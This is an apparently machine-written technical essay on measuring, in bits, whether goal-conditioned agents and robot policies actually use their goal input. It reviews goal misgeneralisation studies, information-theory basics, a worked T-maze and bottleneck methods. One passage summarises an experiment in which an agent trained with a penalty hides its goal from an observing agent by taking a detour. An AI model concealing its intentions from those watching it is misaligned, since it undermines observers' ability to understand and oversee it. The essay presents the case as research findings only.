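# Information-bottleneck attribution as a test of whether an agent reads its goal

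## Goal-conditioned agents and goal misgeneralisation

Information-bottleneck attribution (IBA) measures how much of a neural network's internal signal the network needs to produce its output. It replaces part of the signal with random noise and counts, in bits, how much must get through to preserve the output. IBA can be applied to an agent's goal, which many artificial agents receive through a separate input, such as a target position, a picture of the wanted result or a written instruction. Training can produce skilled behaviour that does not depend on this input, and an observer would not notice while conditions resemble training. The parts of a test for this defect have been published, but apparently no study has combined them and run the full test.

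In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, a courier robot might deliver parcels in an office building, with a clerk typing in a room number for each one. The state, s, is the readings from the robot's camera and position sensors at a given moment. The action, a, is what the robot does next, such as driving forward, turning left or setting the parcel down. The policy is the rule for choosing actions based on states, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability, π(a|s). The reward is the score the robot is trained to increase, such as one point for every parcel that reaches the right room. The training distribution is the range of situations the robot meets while it learns and how often each occurs.

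The robot serves many rooms, so its policy receives the typed room number through a second input, called the goal input. Such a policy is goal-conditioned and is written π(a|s,g), where g is the goal. A policy with this form does not necessarily use g. Suppose that in training every parcel for room 12 came in a blue box and every parcel for room 14 in a red one. A policy that chose the room by box colour would then get exactly as much reward as one that chose it by the number.

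Here, a policy "reads" its goal input if changing that input while keeping the state fixed changes the policy's action probabilities. Otherwise, the policy is goal-blind. This definition does not require the network to understand anything.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may stop behaving capably, or it may skilfully pursue a goal nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) studies the second case separately. Suppose someone trains an agent on a reward R and then changes some aspect of the environment. The agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it now earns little reward, still behaves capably, and appears to maximise some other reward R′. This kind of goal is called a proxy goal, because pursuing it earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal in training but does not do so elsewhere.

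Low reward alone does not show goal misgeneralisation, because an agent can also get low reward by losing its capabilities. Langosco and colleagues illustrate a loss of capability in their conference slides with a video-game agent whose picture has the wrong contrast. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both capability loss and goal misgeneralisation in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot smoothly around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past reward. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's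 competence made its result worse.

An observer can invent a goal for almost any behaviour, so "looks as though it were maximising" needs a precise definition. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. The first, p_agt(τ), is the trajectory's probability averaged over many possible reward functions, assuming that an agent is pursuing one of them. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over mechanical rules that pursue no goal. Goal misgeneralisation then means that test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. They checked this on constructed paths through a small grid. A path that headed efficiently for the goal's old location was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as a path to its true location. A path that mostly wandered at random was rated 0.07. The calculation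 quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the video games below they showed only that a plausible proxy goal fits the behaviour.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they take to mean that a little extra tuning would enable it to do the task. If the system lacks that capability, they would call the failure one of capability. Neither definition requires a goal stored inside the network.

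### CoinRun and the maze

CoinRun is a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always placing the coin against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they tested the agent with the coin in random reachable places, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding hazards as well as before.

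"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" both fit that behaviour. To distinguish between them, the team made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. By contrast, the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The team also used attribution, which scores the parts of an input by how much they matter to an output, to map which pixels affected the critic's estimate. The wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The team concluded that the coin might still matter somewhat, and a map without units can't support a much stronger conclusion.

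Their first maze experiment has the same design. A mouse agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a randomly generated maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Much less randomisation was enough to make a difference in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made agents go for it far more reliably, and higher shares helped further. The team also calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it could not see it. Even agents that had never seen a displaced coin in training missed it less often than that, so the coin apparently still had a small influence on them.

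The 2% figure does not carry over reliably to other tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the CoinRun experiments tested no share between 0 and 2%. In their own mazes, they varied the share from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese was usually in a corner, standard training misgeneralised until about 10% of levels had it elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. Their theory explains why some threshold should exist. If returns range from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training levels in which the proxy goal and the true goal call for different behaviour, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, that policy can score well enough to count as fully trained. The theorem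 shows that misgeneralisation is possible below the threshold, but it does not predict which policy training will find.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives fairly good reason to think that an agent's apparent goal outside training is more than noise, even in these toy settings. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to reach particular objects, in one or two stages, and then offered each agent a choice between two objects in 276 different pairings. A single desirability score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings held back from the fitting, although training had not required such consistency. Preferences from the first stage also tended to persist after the second.

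None of the CoinRun or maze agents in the 2022 experiments had a goal input. They saw pixels, and the goal was an object in the picture, so their policies have the form π(a|s), with the coin as part of s. An experimenter can test whether the action depends on the coin, but cannot give the agent a different goal without changing the scene. The courier robot receives its goal separately, so an experimenter can change it, delete it or add noise to it while keeping everything else fixed. A separate input does not settle which goal the agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) built a simple environment in which they could specify some goals explicitly and others not. Agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment were selecting the goal.

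### Unread, misread and overridden goals

The best evidence on agents with a real goal input now comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Much of it uses LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks divided into four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). The policies fail in three different ways.

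In the bluntest case, the agent doesn't read its goal at all, and the courier robot steers by box colour whatever the clerk types. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported that removing the instruction from OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, only lowered its success on the Object suite from 98.4% to 98.2%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported much the same result with a blank instruction. Fei, Wang and colleagues then kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. This fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation well. When Fang and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT new requests in familiar scenes, it completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%, so it had kept its skill.

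Whether a policy counts as goal-blind depends on where one looks, though. In LIBERO's Goal suite a single scene serves ten tasks, so the picture does not give the task away, and there Fang and colleagues saw OpenVLA-OFT drop from 97.9% to 10.0% without its instruction. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports the same pattern for another policy: 95.8% to 9.2% on Goal, and a loss of at most 11.2 points on any other suite. Without an instruction a policy can only average over the tasks that the scene allows, and with ten equally likely tasks it ends up committing to one at random, hence a success rate near one in ten. (For OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues found the large drop in the Long suite instead. The two results do not agree.)

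A misread goal is harder to spot than an ignored one, because the goal input does affect the action. For example, after an office renumbers its doors, a courier robot might still take parcels for 12 to the place where 12 used to be. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in π0, a family of VLAs. π0 used the instruction to select a remembered location, regardless of which object was there. When they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same, π0 closed its gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old location. They then left the scene unchanged and requested a different object, and π0 went to where that object had stood in its own training task.

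π0.5, a newer member of the family, does this most of the time, but not always. It reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, or 29 on a stricter count that excludes lucky hits. Zhang and colleagues traced the instruction along two routes inside the network. When they stopped the image-processing part from using the instruction, the 29 successes fell to 0. When they instead blocked the direct route from instruction to action, successes rose to 64. The instruction therefore steered the arm towards the moved object through image processing and towards the wrong place through the direct route, and the direct route had the stronger effect.

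When a goal is overridden, the policy follows its goal input in training conditions, but something else determines its behaviour outside them. For example, most parcels come in plain boxes and the courier robot goes by the number, but it takes a blue box to room 12 whatever the number is. In tests by Fang and colleagues, π0 clearly needed its instruction on the standard tasks, since removing it cut average success from 94.2% to 18.5%. Given new requests in familiar scenes, however, π0 touched the requested object in 28.8% of trials and the object of the old task in 63.0%. For one group of requests, removing the old object from the scene raised contact with the requested object from 70.9% to 92.7%, so the old object was probably what overrode the instruction.

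Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, give the most detailed picture of an override. They asked four robot policies for a different visible, reachable object in a familiar scene, and the robots moved towards the original object in between 86.5% and 98.3% of trials. Yet the policies were sensitive to language, since replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the Goal suite from 98.0% to 11.7%. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activity could also recover the name of the newly requested object with high accuracy, so the networks encoded the request even though it rarely determined where the arm went. Every object requested in simulation also appeared in the training data, which makes the failures hard to attribute to missing skill. The stricter definition by Shah and colleagues requires ruling out that explanation.

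Some models fall under more than one of the headings "unread", "misread" and "overridden". Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 mostly follows a changed request to a remembered place, while Jiang and colleagues found that it mostly stays with the scene's old target. The results may differ because the two studies built their requests differently and Zhang and colleagues counted only five pairs of scene and request. Whatever the reason, the labels apply to a policy in a given set of situations, not to a model in general.

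A test of reading should detect an unread goal. If the actions carry no information about the goal in states where different goals call for different actions, the policy is not using the goal there. The test would not detect a misread goal. π0's movements depend heavily on the instruction, and an experimenter has to see where the gripper closes to learn that the dependence is of the wrong kind. For an overridden goal, the result depends on the scene. In training conditions, the test would show the expected dependence on the goal. When the rival cue is present, it should show much less, though perhaps not zero, since Jiang and colleagues found that changed instructions shifted the policies' intermediate action predictions even when the arm ended up at the old target. The test also has to measure what reaches the action, because a measure of what the network stores would have missed the failure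 in those four policies.

### Bits, from a coin flip

"How much" the action depends on the goal needs a unit, and information theory supplies the bit. One bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin flip. In general, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit and an outcome with a one-in-eight chance carries 3. (Formulas with natural logarithms give the answer in nats; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

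Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its flips are easier to predict. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

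The divergence is the average extra surprise when outcomes follow P but you expect Q. It is about 0.53 bits per flip if you mistake the bent coin for a fair one and about 0.74 if you mistake a fair coin for the bent one, so the order of the two distributions matters. The divergence is zero only when they are identical. It also applies to continuous quantities, such as the activity of an artificial neuron, with an integral in place of the sum.

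Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. A friend flips a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result. If the call is always right, it gives you 1 bit about the coin. If the friend pays no attention to the coin and always calls "heads", it gives you 0. If the call is wrong one time in ten, you are left after each call with a 90–10 guess, whose entropy is 0.47 bits, and the call has therefore given you the remaining 0.53:

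I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. That 0.53 is the same number as the KL divergence of the 90–10 coin from the fair one, and the match is no accident. Mutual information equals the average KL divergence between what you believe about X after learning Y and what you believed before. It can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so if the clerk only ever chooses between two equally likely rooms, no action can reveal more than 1 bit about the choice.

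For the courier robot, the coin is the typed room number and the call is the robot's movement. The state has to be accounted for separately, because a blue box may reveal the destination before the robot moves. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), does this by computing the mutual information between X and Y for each value of Z and averaging the results. Setting X to the action A, Y to the goal G and Z to the state S gives the action-goal information, I(A;G|S), which is the number of bits the action carries about the goal once the state is known.

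## Measuring in bits how far actions depend on the goal

Action-goal information, I(A;G|S), comes from comparing two policies. One is the agent's policy with a particular goal, π(a|s,g). The other is the default policy, which averages the agent's policy over all the goals it might have received:

π₀(a|s) = Σ_g p(g) π(a|s,g)

Here p(g) is the probability of goal g. Suppose the courier robot comes to a fork with half of its rooms on each side, and always takes the correct turning. Given a room number, it is certain to go one way. Its default policy goes left half the time, which is what you would expect if you did not know the room number, though the robot never actually behaves like that.

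At any one state and goal, the KL divergence between the two policies measures how far the goal has shifted the action probabilities. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, write action-goal information as the average of this divergence over the goals and the states that the agent visits:

I(A;G|S) = E[ D( π(a|s,g) ‖ π₀(a|s) ) ]

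(The formula assumes that the state gives nothing away about the goal. The blue boxes will break that assumption shortly.)

The average is zero exactly when the policy is goal-blind on the states and goals averaged over. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average can be zero only if every term is zero, which means π(a|s,g) equals π₀(a|s) for every goal. Conversely, if a policy has the same action probabilities for every goal, their average π₀(a|s) equals them, and every term is zero. Strouse and colleagues explain that at zero, an onlooker can't guess the goal from the actions any better than chance.

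The estimate is easy for an agent with a few possible actions and goals. You draw a goal, run an episode, and at each step run the network again on the same state with each of the other goals to get the default policy. You then compute the divergence and average it over steps and episodes. Continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, need an approximation. Strouse and colleagues suggest sampling actions, or treating both policies as normal distributions, which gives an upper bound. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, prove that the same quantity cannot rise, and can fall, as training goals become more distant. They consider it difficult to measure in a neural-network policy, so they instead measure how strongly a tiny change in the goal input changes the action, and acknowledge that this does not estimate I(A;G|S).

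### A T-maze worked by hand

*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) mentions a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the foot of the T and the goal is at one end of the bar. This maze is small enough to work through completely. Let the stem have four corridor cells with a junction above them, and let the two goals be equally likely. The agent moves up one cell per step until it reaches the junction, where turning left or right ends the episode. Each episode therefore has five actions.

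An agent that always obeys moves up in the corridor whichever goal it has, so its own policy and its default policy both give "up" a probability of 1. The divergence is log₂(1/1) = 0 bits. At the junction, an agent with the left goal turns left with probability 1, while its default policy turns left with probability ½. The divergence is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit, and the right goal gives the same result. The average over the episode is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.2 bits per step.

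If the agent turns the wrong way one time in ten, its default policy at the junction is still 50–50, because the errors in the two directions balance. The divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, the same amount conveyed by the friend who miscalled one coin flip in ten. An agent that always turns left still reaches the goal in half of its episodes, but its default policy also always turns left, so it scores 0 bits everywhere.

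The result changes if the goal is on the left in 90% of episodes. For the agent that always turns toward the goal, the default policy at the junction now turns left 90% of the time. A left goal therefore shifts the action distribution from this default by only log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, while a right goal shifts it by log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 split. The agent that always turns left still scores 0 bits, but it now succeeds in 90% of episodes.

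| Goals | Agent | Bits at the junction | Bits per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | always obeys | 1 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 50–50 | obeys 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 50–50 | always turns the wrong way | 1 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 50–50 | always turns left | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 90–10 | always obeys | 0.47 | 0.09 | 100% |
| 90–10 | always turns left | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The agent that always turns the wrong way misreads the goal, but it still gets a perfect score in bits because its action depends completely on the goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version for the information that a whole trajectory carries about a person's goal. Swapping which goal leads to which behaviour leaves this information unchanged, but can reduce the rate at which people attain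 their goals to zero. In the paper's example with two goals, the trajectory carries 0.9 bits before and after the swap, while attainment drops from 90% to zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that with two equally likely goals, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time must score at least 0.531 bits, which is the score of the agent that turns the wrong way one time in ten. An agent that instead stopped one time in ten would succeed just as often but score 0.9 bits, because a turn would always identify the goal and a stop would give no information about it.

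A success rate on its own is harder to interpret. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) define goal sensitivity as how much better an agent does when given the goal that earns the reward than when given a randomly chosen one. They prove that, with N equally likely goals, performance equals goal sensitivity plus 1/N if the reward depends on being at the goal at an exact time, or on the discounted share of time spent there. A goal-blind agent then scores exactly 1/N, much as OpenVLA-OFT did on LIBERO's Goal suite without its instruction. The equation no longer holds if the agent only has to reach the goal at some point before a deadline. In a T-maze with time to spare and no penalty for a wrong turn, an agent could try the left end and then the right one, and succeed every time without reading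 the goal.

### The choice of goals and states

An agent that always obeys scores 0.47 bits on lopsided goals, and an agent that errs one time in ten scores 0.53 on balanced ones. Comparing these scores directly would rank the agents in the wrong order. Using balanced goals for both agents avoids this problem. If that isn't possible, a tester can divide each score by the highest score possible with the goals used, which gives the first agent 100% and the second 53%.

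The highest possible score is often much lower than the entropy of the goals. If each arm of the T led to fifty offices, the goal would have an entropy of about 6.6 bits, but the score at the junction could be at most 1 bit, because there are only two ways to turn. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point about trajectories. If a hundred goals produce only two behaviours, a trajectory reveals at most 1 bit about the goal. A low score can therefore mean that the situation limits how much the goal can affect the agent's actions.

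The link between goals and states matters even more. In the courier robot's training, a blue box always meant room 12, so the action could carry no further information about the goal. The true conditional mutual information is therefore zero for every policy, including one that reads the number faithfully. The average-divergence formula instead weights the goals in its default policy by p(g), regardless of which goals occur with blue boxes, so it includes how the network would respond to a blue box and the number 14. Under this formula, a robot that obeys the number scores 1 bit and a robot that goes by colour scores 0. The formula overstates I(A;G|S) when state and goal are linked, but its result is more useful for testing whether the agent reads its goal. The simplest remedy is to draw test goals independently of the state, which makes the two quantities equal.

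The result also depends on which states the agent visits. If the T-maze had 99 corridor cells, the obedient agent's average would fall from 0.2 to 0.01 bits per step, although it would behave the same way at the junction. An agent that got stuck in the corridor would score 0 even if it would have obeyed at the junction.

Even two agents that are equally good at the same task can differ in how much their actions depend on the goal. Strouse and colleagues trained an agent in a 5×5 grid with a goal in either the top left or the top right corner, and added a small bonus or penalty for action-goal information. With the bonus, the agent moved sideways towards its goal from the first step. With the penalty, it went straight up for as long as it could before turning, without giving up reward. A second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first, took about 30% longer to reach it when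 the first had been trained with the penalty. With neither bonus nor penalty, the first agent learned a mixture of the two styles that varied with chance differences in how training started and proceeded. Ordinary training can therefore produce two equally successful agents with different average bits, so a modest difference in that average is weak evidence that one agent is more obedient.

In a second game by Strouse and colleagues, the agent needed a key to enter a door. It could pick up either a key for one door or a more distant master key that opened both. An agent with no penalty on goal information always took the short route. An agent with the penalty hid its goal by going out of its way for the master key from about half of its starting positions, although this delayed its reward. The penalty can therefore change what an agent does, as well as when it commits to a goal.

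### Decision states

Reporting the bits for each state keeps long corridors from diluting the result. The junction is the only decision state in the T-maze, meaning a state where different goals require different actions. Goyal and colleagues contrast decision states with bottleneck states, which lie on many rewarding paths and include every cell in the T-maze.

Their definition of a decision state differs slightly from the one used here. They count any state where the agent departs from its default policy. That works for agents that read their goals, but it would make a test of reading circular. An agent that always turns left never departs from its default policy, so it would have no decision states and could not fail the test. The tester has to identify decision states from the task instead, using either its layout or the behaviour of an agent known to be competent.

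van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, computed such a map. They defined relevant goal information as the smallest amount of action-goal information that allows a given level of performance. Their environment was a grid of six rooms in which any free cell inside a room could be the goal, and the agent could move north, south, east or west. For the policy with the highest performance, they calculated how many bits about the goal the action carried in each cell.

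Goal information varied less neatly across this map than in the T-maze. Choosing an action took more goal information in central cells than in remote ones, because from the middle the goal could lie in any direction, while from a far corner it was usually in the same direction. The amount peaked locally in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, especially where routes between different doorways crossed. The doorways themselves often required less than the cells beside them, since only two actions are useful in a doorway. In an environment like this, a tester would do better to compare the agent's bits in each cell with the bits that a good policy needs there than to sort states into two groups.

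Even then, a shortfall need not be a defect. When van Dijk and colleagues limited the goal information, the agent could still reach close to 90% of the maximum performance with about half the information that the best policy used. An agent that reads half as much as it could might therefore be leaving out only information that adds little to its performance. But if it reads nothing in a cell where goals call for different actions, it is ignoring its goal there.

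Later researchers used these states for other purposes. In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, van Dijk and Polani (2011) used states where new goal information becomes relevant as subgoals, so that an agent could plan a long task in stages. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies much the same idea to people. It looks for "Critical Decision Points", where policies for different goals disagree most about the next action, because a robot learns most about a person's goal by watching the person's actions there.

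### A bottleneck trained into the agent

InfoBot trains an agent to maximise its reward minus β × I(A;G|S), where I(A;G|S) is the action-goal information and β is the penalty per bit. Goyal and colleagues wanted agents to learn habits that work for many goals and to depart from them only when doing so brings enough extra reward, because such habits should carry over to new environments.

Computing I(A;G|S) directly requires averaging over all possible goals, which is often impractical. InfoBot therefore splits the policy into two networks with a narrow channel between them. An encoder takes the state and the goal and outputs a probability distribution, from which the program samples a code z. A decoder then takes the state and z, but not the goal, and outputs the action probabilities. In a given state, the goal can therefore affect the action only through z.

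The training penalty is β times the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for z and a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the encoder produces the fixed distribution whatever the goal is, then z is pure noise, the penalty is zero, and the decoder has to act on the state alone. To send information about the goal, the encoder must shift or narrow its distribution, which raises the penalty. In the T-maze, the successful agent with the lowest penalty would send noise in the corridor and information about the goal at the junction.

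The penalty limits the action-goal information because of two inequalities:

I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S) ≤ E[ D( p(z|s,g) ‖ q(z) ) ]

Here p(z|s,g) is the encoder's distribution and q(z) is the fixed reference. The first inequality is the data-processing inequality. Processing cannot add information about the goal that was not in its input, so the action cannot reveal more about the goal than z does. The second holds because InfoBot measures the divergence from q(z), while mutual information is the average divergence from the true average distribution of z. Any other reference makes the average divergence larger.

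The KL term can be much larger than the information the action carries about the goal. Suppose z is a single number, and at the junction the encoder draws it from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +2 for the left goal and −2 for the right goal. The decoder turns left if z is positive. It turns the wrong way about 2.3% of the time, so the action carries about 0.84 bits about the goal, while the KL term is 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. A KL term near zero would show that the action hardly depended on the goal, but a KL term of 2.9 bits does not show that the action carries close to 2.9 bits about it. In principle, the encoder could send a detailed description of the goal to a decoder that did not use it, although the penalty discourages this.

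Goyal and colleagues tested InfoBot in MiniGrid, a package of simple grid worlds in which the agent sees only a few squares around it. In the MultiRoom task, the agent starts at one end of a chain of rooms and must reach a green square in the last one. In FindObj, it starts in the middle of nine connected rooms and must reach an object in one of the outer ones. They trained the agents on small versions of these tasks and tested them on larger ones. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary goal-conditioned agent with the same learning algorithm, A2C, and an agent with InfoBot's two networks but no penalty (β = 0).

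On FindObj, InfoBot succeeded in 81% of episodes in the medium-sized rooms and 61% in the large ones. The ordinary agent managed 56% and 36%, and the agent with no penalty 44% and 24%, so the improvement came from the penalty, not the architecture. Goyal and colleagues tried five values of β and reported the best, which favours InfoBot somewhat but probably does not explain gaps this large. On MultiRoom, InfoBot trained with two rooms and learned to solve chains of ten small rooms almost perfectly, while the ordinary agent solved fewer than half.

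These results measure generalisation, and better generalisation is not evidence that an agent reads its goal more. In MultiRoom, InfoBot learned to follow the walls, which works in a chain of rooms wherever the goal is. In FindObj, it kept to the middle of the rooms and went from doorway to doorway, which let it see whether the object was there. Both habits need little information from the goal input, which is what the penalty was designed to encourage.

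In the maze tasks, the goal input was the agent's relative distance to the goal, which changes as the agent moves. Since the agent could see only its immediate surroundings, this input also gave it information about its own position. Some of the bits that passed through the bottleneck may therefore have helped the agent work out where it was. To measure how far actions depend on the destination alone, a tester would need a goal input that stays fixed, like the courier robot's room number.

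A further experiment suggests that the bottleneck picks out states that are useful to visit, even in mazes larger than those used to train it. Goyal and colleagues froze the encoder from an agent trained on two rooms and gave a new agent extra reward for visiting states with a high KL term, with less reward for repeated visits. With three rooms, the new agent succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 95% for each of two standard exploration methods, one that rewards curiosity and one that rewards reaching rarely visited states. With five rooms, the new agent succeeded 85% of the time, the curiosity method 54%, and the other method 0%. These results are only indirect evidence that the states with a high KL term were decision states.

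### Access to the goal only when needed

InfoBot's encoder receives the goal at every step, even when it then sends only noise. In *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (VBB), Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020) instead use a small network that takes only the state as input and sets a probability of access. The decoder receives the full goal with that probability and random noise otherwise. At steps without access, no part of the network uses the goal, so the policy is goal-blind by construction. An experimenter can therefore count how often the agent uses its goal.

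The team trained the VBB in two-room mazes, then recorded 500 trajectories in twelve-room mazes to see whether the agent used its goal near junctions and doorways. They report 76% for the VBB, 60% for InfoBot, and 62% for an agent that could look up the goal as one of its actions, with a small loss in reward. The pattern is what you would expect from the T-maze, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The caption describes them as the share of steps near a junction in which the agent accessed the goal, while the text describes checking whether the agent was near a junction when it accessed the goal. InfoBot's 60% also can't be a plain count of accesses, because InfoBot takes in the goal at every step.

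In a related maze experiment, the VBB controlled access to the output of a compute-heavy planning program instead of the goal. The agent made 72% of its requests near junctions and 28% in hallways. This split is clearer, but its significance depends on how much of the route was near a junction. If three quarters of it was, requests made at random times would have produced about the same split.

In larger mazes, the VBB also did better than InfoBot. After training on the smallest version of FindObj, it succeeded in 64% of episodes in the medium-sized rooms and 52% in the large ones, compared with 46% and 22% for InfoBot. An agent that accessed its goal at random times succeeded in 38% and 12%, so it mattered when the agent accessed the goal. InfoBot had scored 81% and 61% on tasks of the same name and size in the earlier paper. The set-ups must have differed, so only comparisons within one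 paper are very informative.

On navigation, the VBB accessed the goal in 20% of steps, and its KL term averaged 3.92 bits, against 4.45 for InfoBot. Both values are well above the information an action could carry. MiniGrid has seven actions, so each choice can carry at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, or 2 bits if the agent chooses only among the four actions relevant to these tasks. Both methods give an upper bound on the information that actions carry about the goal, and here the bound was too loose to serve as an estimate.

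The VBB's derivation also assumes that the goal and the state are independent. Goyal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it did not seem to hurt their results in practice. It could matter a good deal for the courier robot. A network that decides from the box alone whether to read the room number could learn in training that a blue box makes the number unnecessary. It would then not read the number even when someone had typed 14.

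All these agents were trained with a penalty for using their goals, so they do not show what an ordinary trained agent reads. A VBB agent may ignore its goal in a hallway because access reduces its reward, while an agent trained without the penalty might let its goal influence every step, or none. Retraining an existing robot with a bottleneck would produce a different policy. Examining the robot's existing policy requires keeping its weights fixed and adding the bottleneck after training, as IBA does.

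## How training produces a policy that ignores its goal

A policy can learn to ignore its goal even when training doesn't penalize reading it. Training strengthens a network's use of an input only to the extent that this improves its score. If the rest of the scene already reveals the goal, reading the goal input improves the score very little.

Most VLAs learn by imitation. People steer a robot through each task many times, and the network learns to give a high probability to the actions they took. The training loss is the average surprisal of those actions, −log₂ π(a|s,g), where a is the action, s is the camera image and g is the instruction.

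### When the scene gives the goal away

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound to show how little the instruction may reduce this loss. The bound comes from *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), by mostly the same team.

With both inputs, the lowest loss any network can reach is H(A|S,G), the uncertainty about the action that remains given the image and the instruction. Without the instruction, it is H(A|S). The gap between the two is the action-goal information in the training data. Mutual information is symmetric, so the gap also equals the amount that the action reveals about the instruction:

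H(A|S) − H(A|S,G) = I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A)

The last term cannot be negative, so the gap cannot exceed H(G|S), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If that uncertainty is at most ε bits, then

L_both ≤ L_image ≤ L_both + ε

where L_both and L_image are the lowest possible losses with and without the instruction.

Suppose that in the courier robot's training data, 99% of blue boxes went to room 12 and the rest to room 14. For a blue box, the uncertainty about the room is 0.08 bits, so reading the room number when the robot is at the fork between the two rooms lowers the loss by at most that much. In the corridor, reading it doesn't lower the loss at all. If one step in fifty is at the fork, the average gain is at most about 0.0016 bits per step. If colour always determined the room, the gain would be zero.

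Xu and colleagues assume that ε is small in most robot datasets. In their example, if a drawer is in view, the instruction is very likely to be to open or close it. (That still leaves up to one bit of uncertainty about which, unless the picture shows whether the drawer is already open.) They also point out that each recording has many frames and only one instruction. *LA4VLA* (2026) puts the ratio at hundreds or even thousands of image-action pairs per instruction.

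Later frames often make an instruction predictable, though the number of frames alone does not. In a scene with ten equally likely tasks, the first frame leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the instruction. Once the arm is reaching for the stove, most of that uncertainty is gone, and a network can continue the movement without the instruction. *ReSteer* (2026) reports a matching pattern in a trained policy. States where the instruction made little difference came in unbroken stretches, particularly mid-task, when the arm was reaching for or carrying something.

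The bound does not predict which policy training will find. If ε is zero, the data favour neither reading the number nor going by colour. If ε is small but positive, a robot that reads the number still does slightly better. Xu and colleagues argue that training drifts towards the image-only policy because it is simpler, which is plausible but does not follow from the bound.

Other research gives some support for such a drift. In *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022), many networks given two identical copies of an input came to rely on one and ignore the other. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) offers a possible reason. When a network's weights start near zero, training first approaches a solution that uses only one input, not necessarily the more useful one. Neither result is about robots following instructions,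 but both make it less surprising that a network would neglect an input that adds little.

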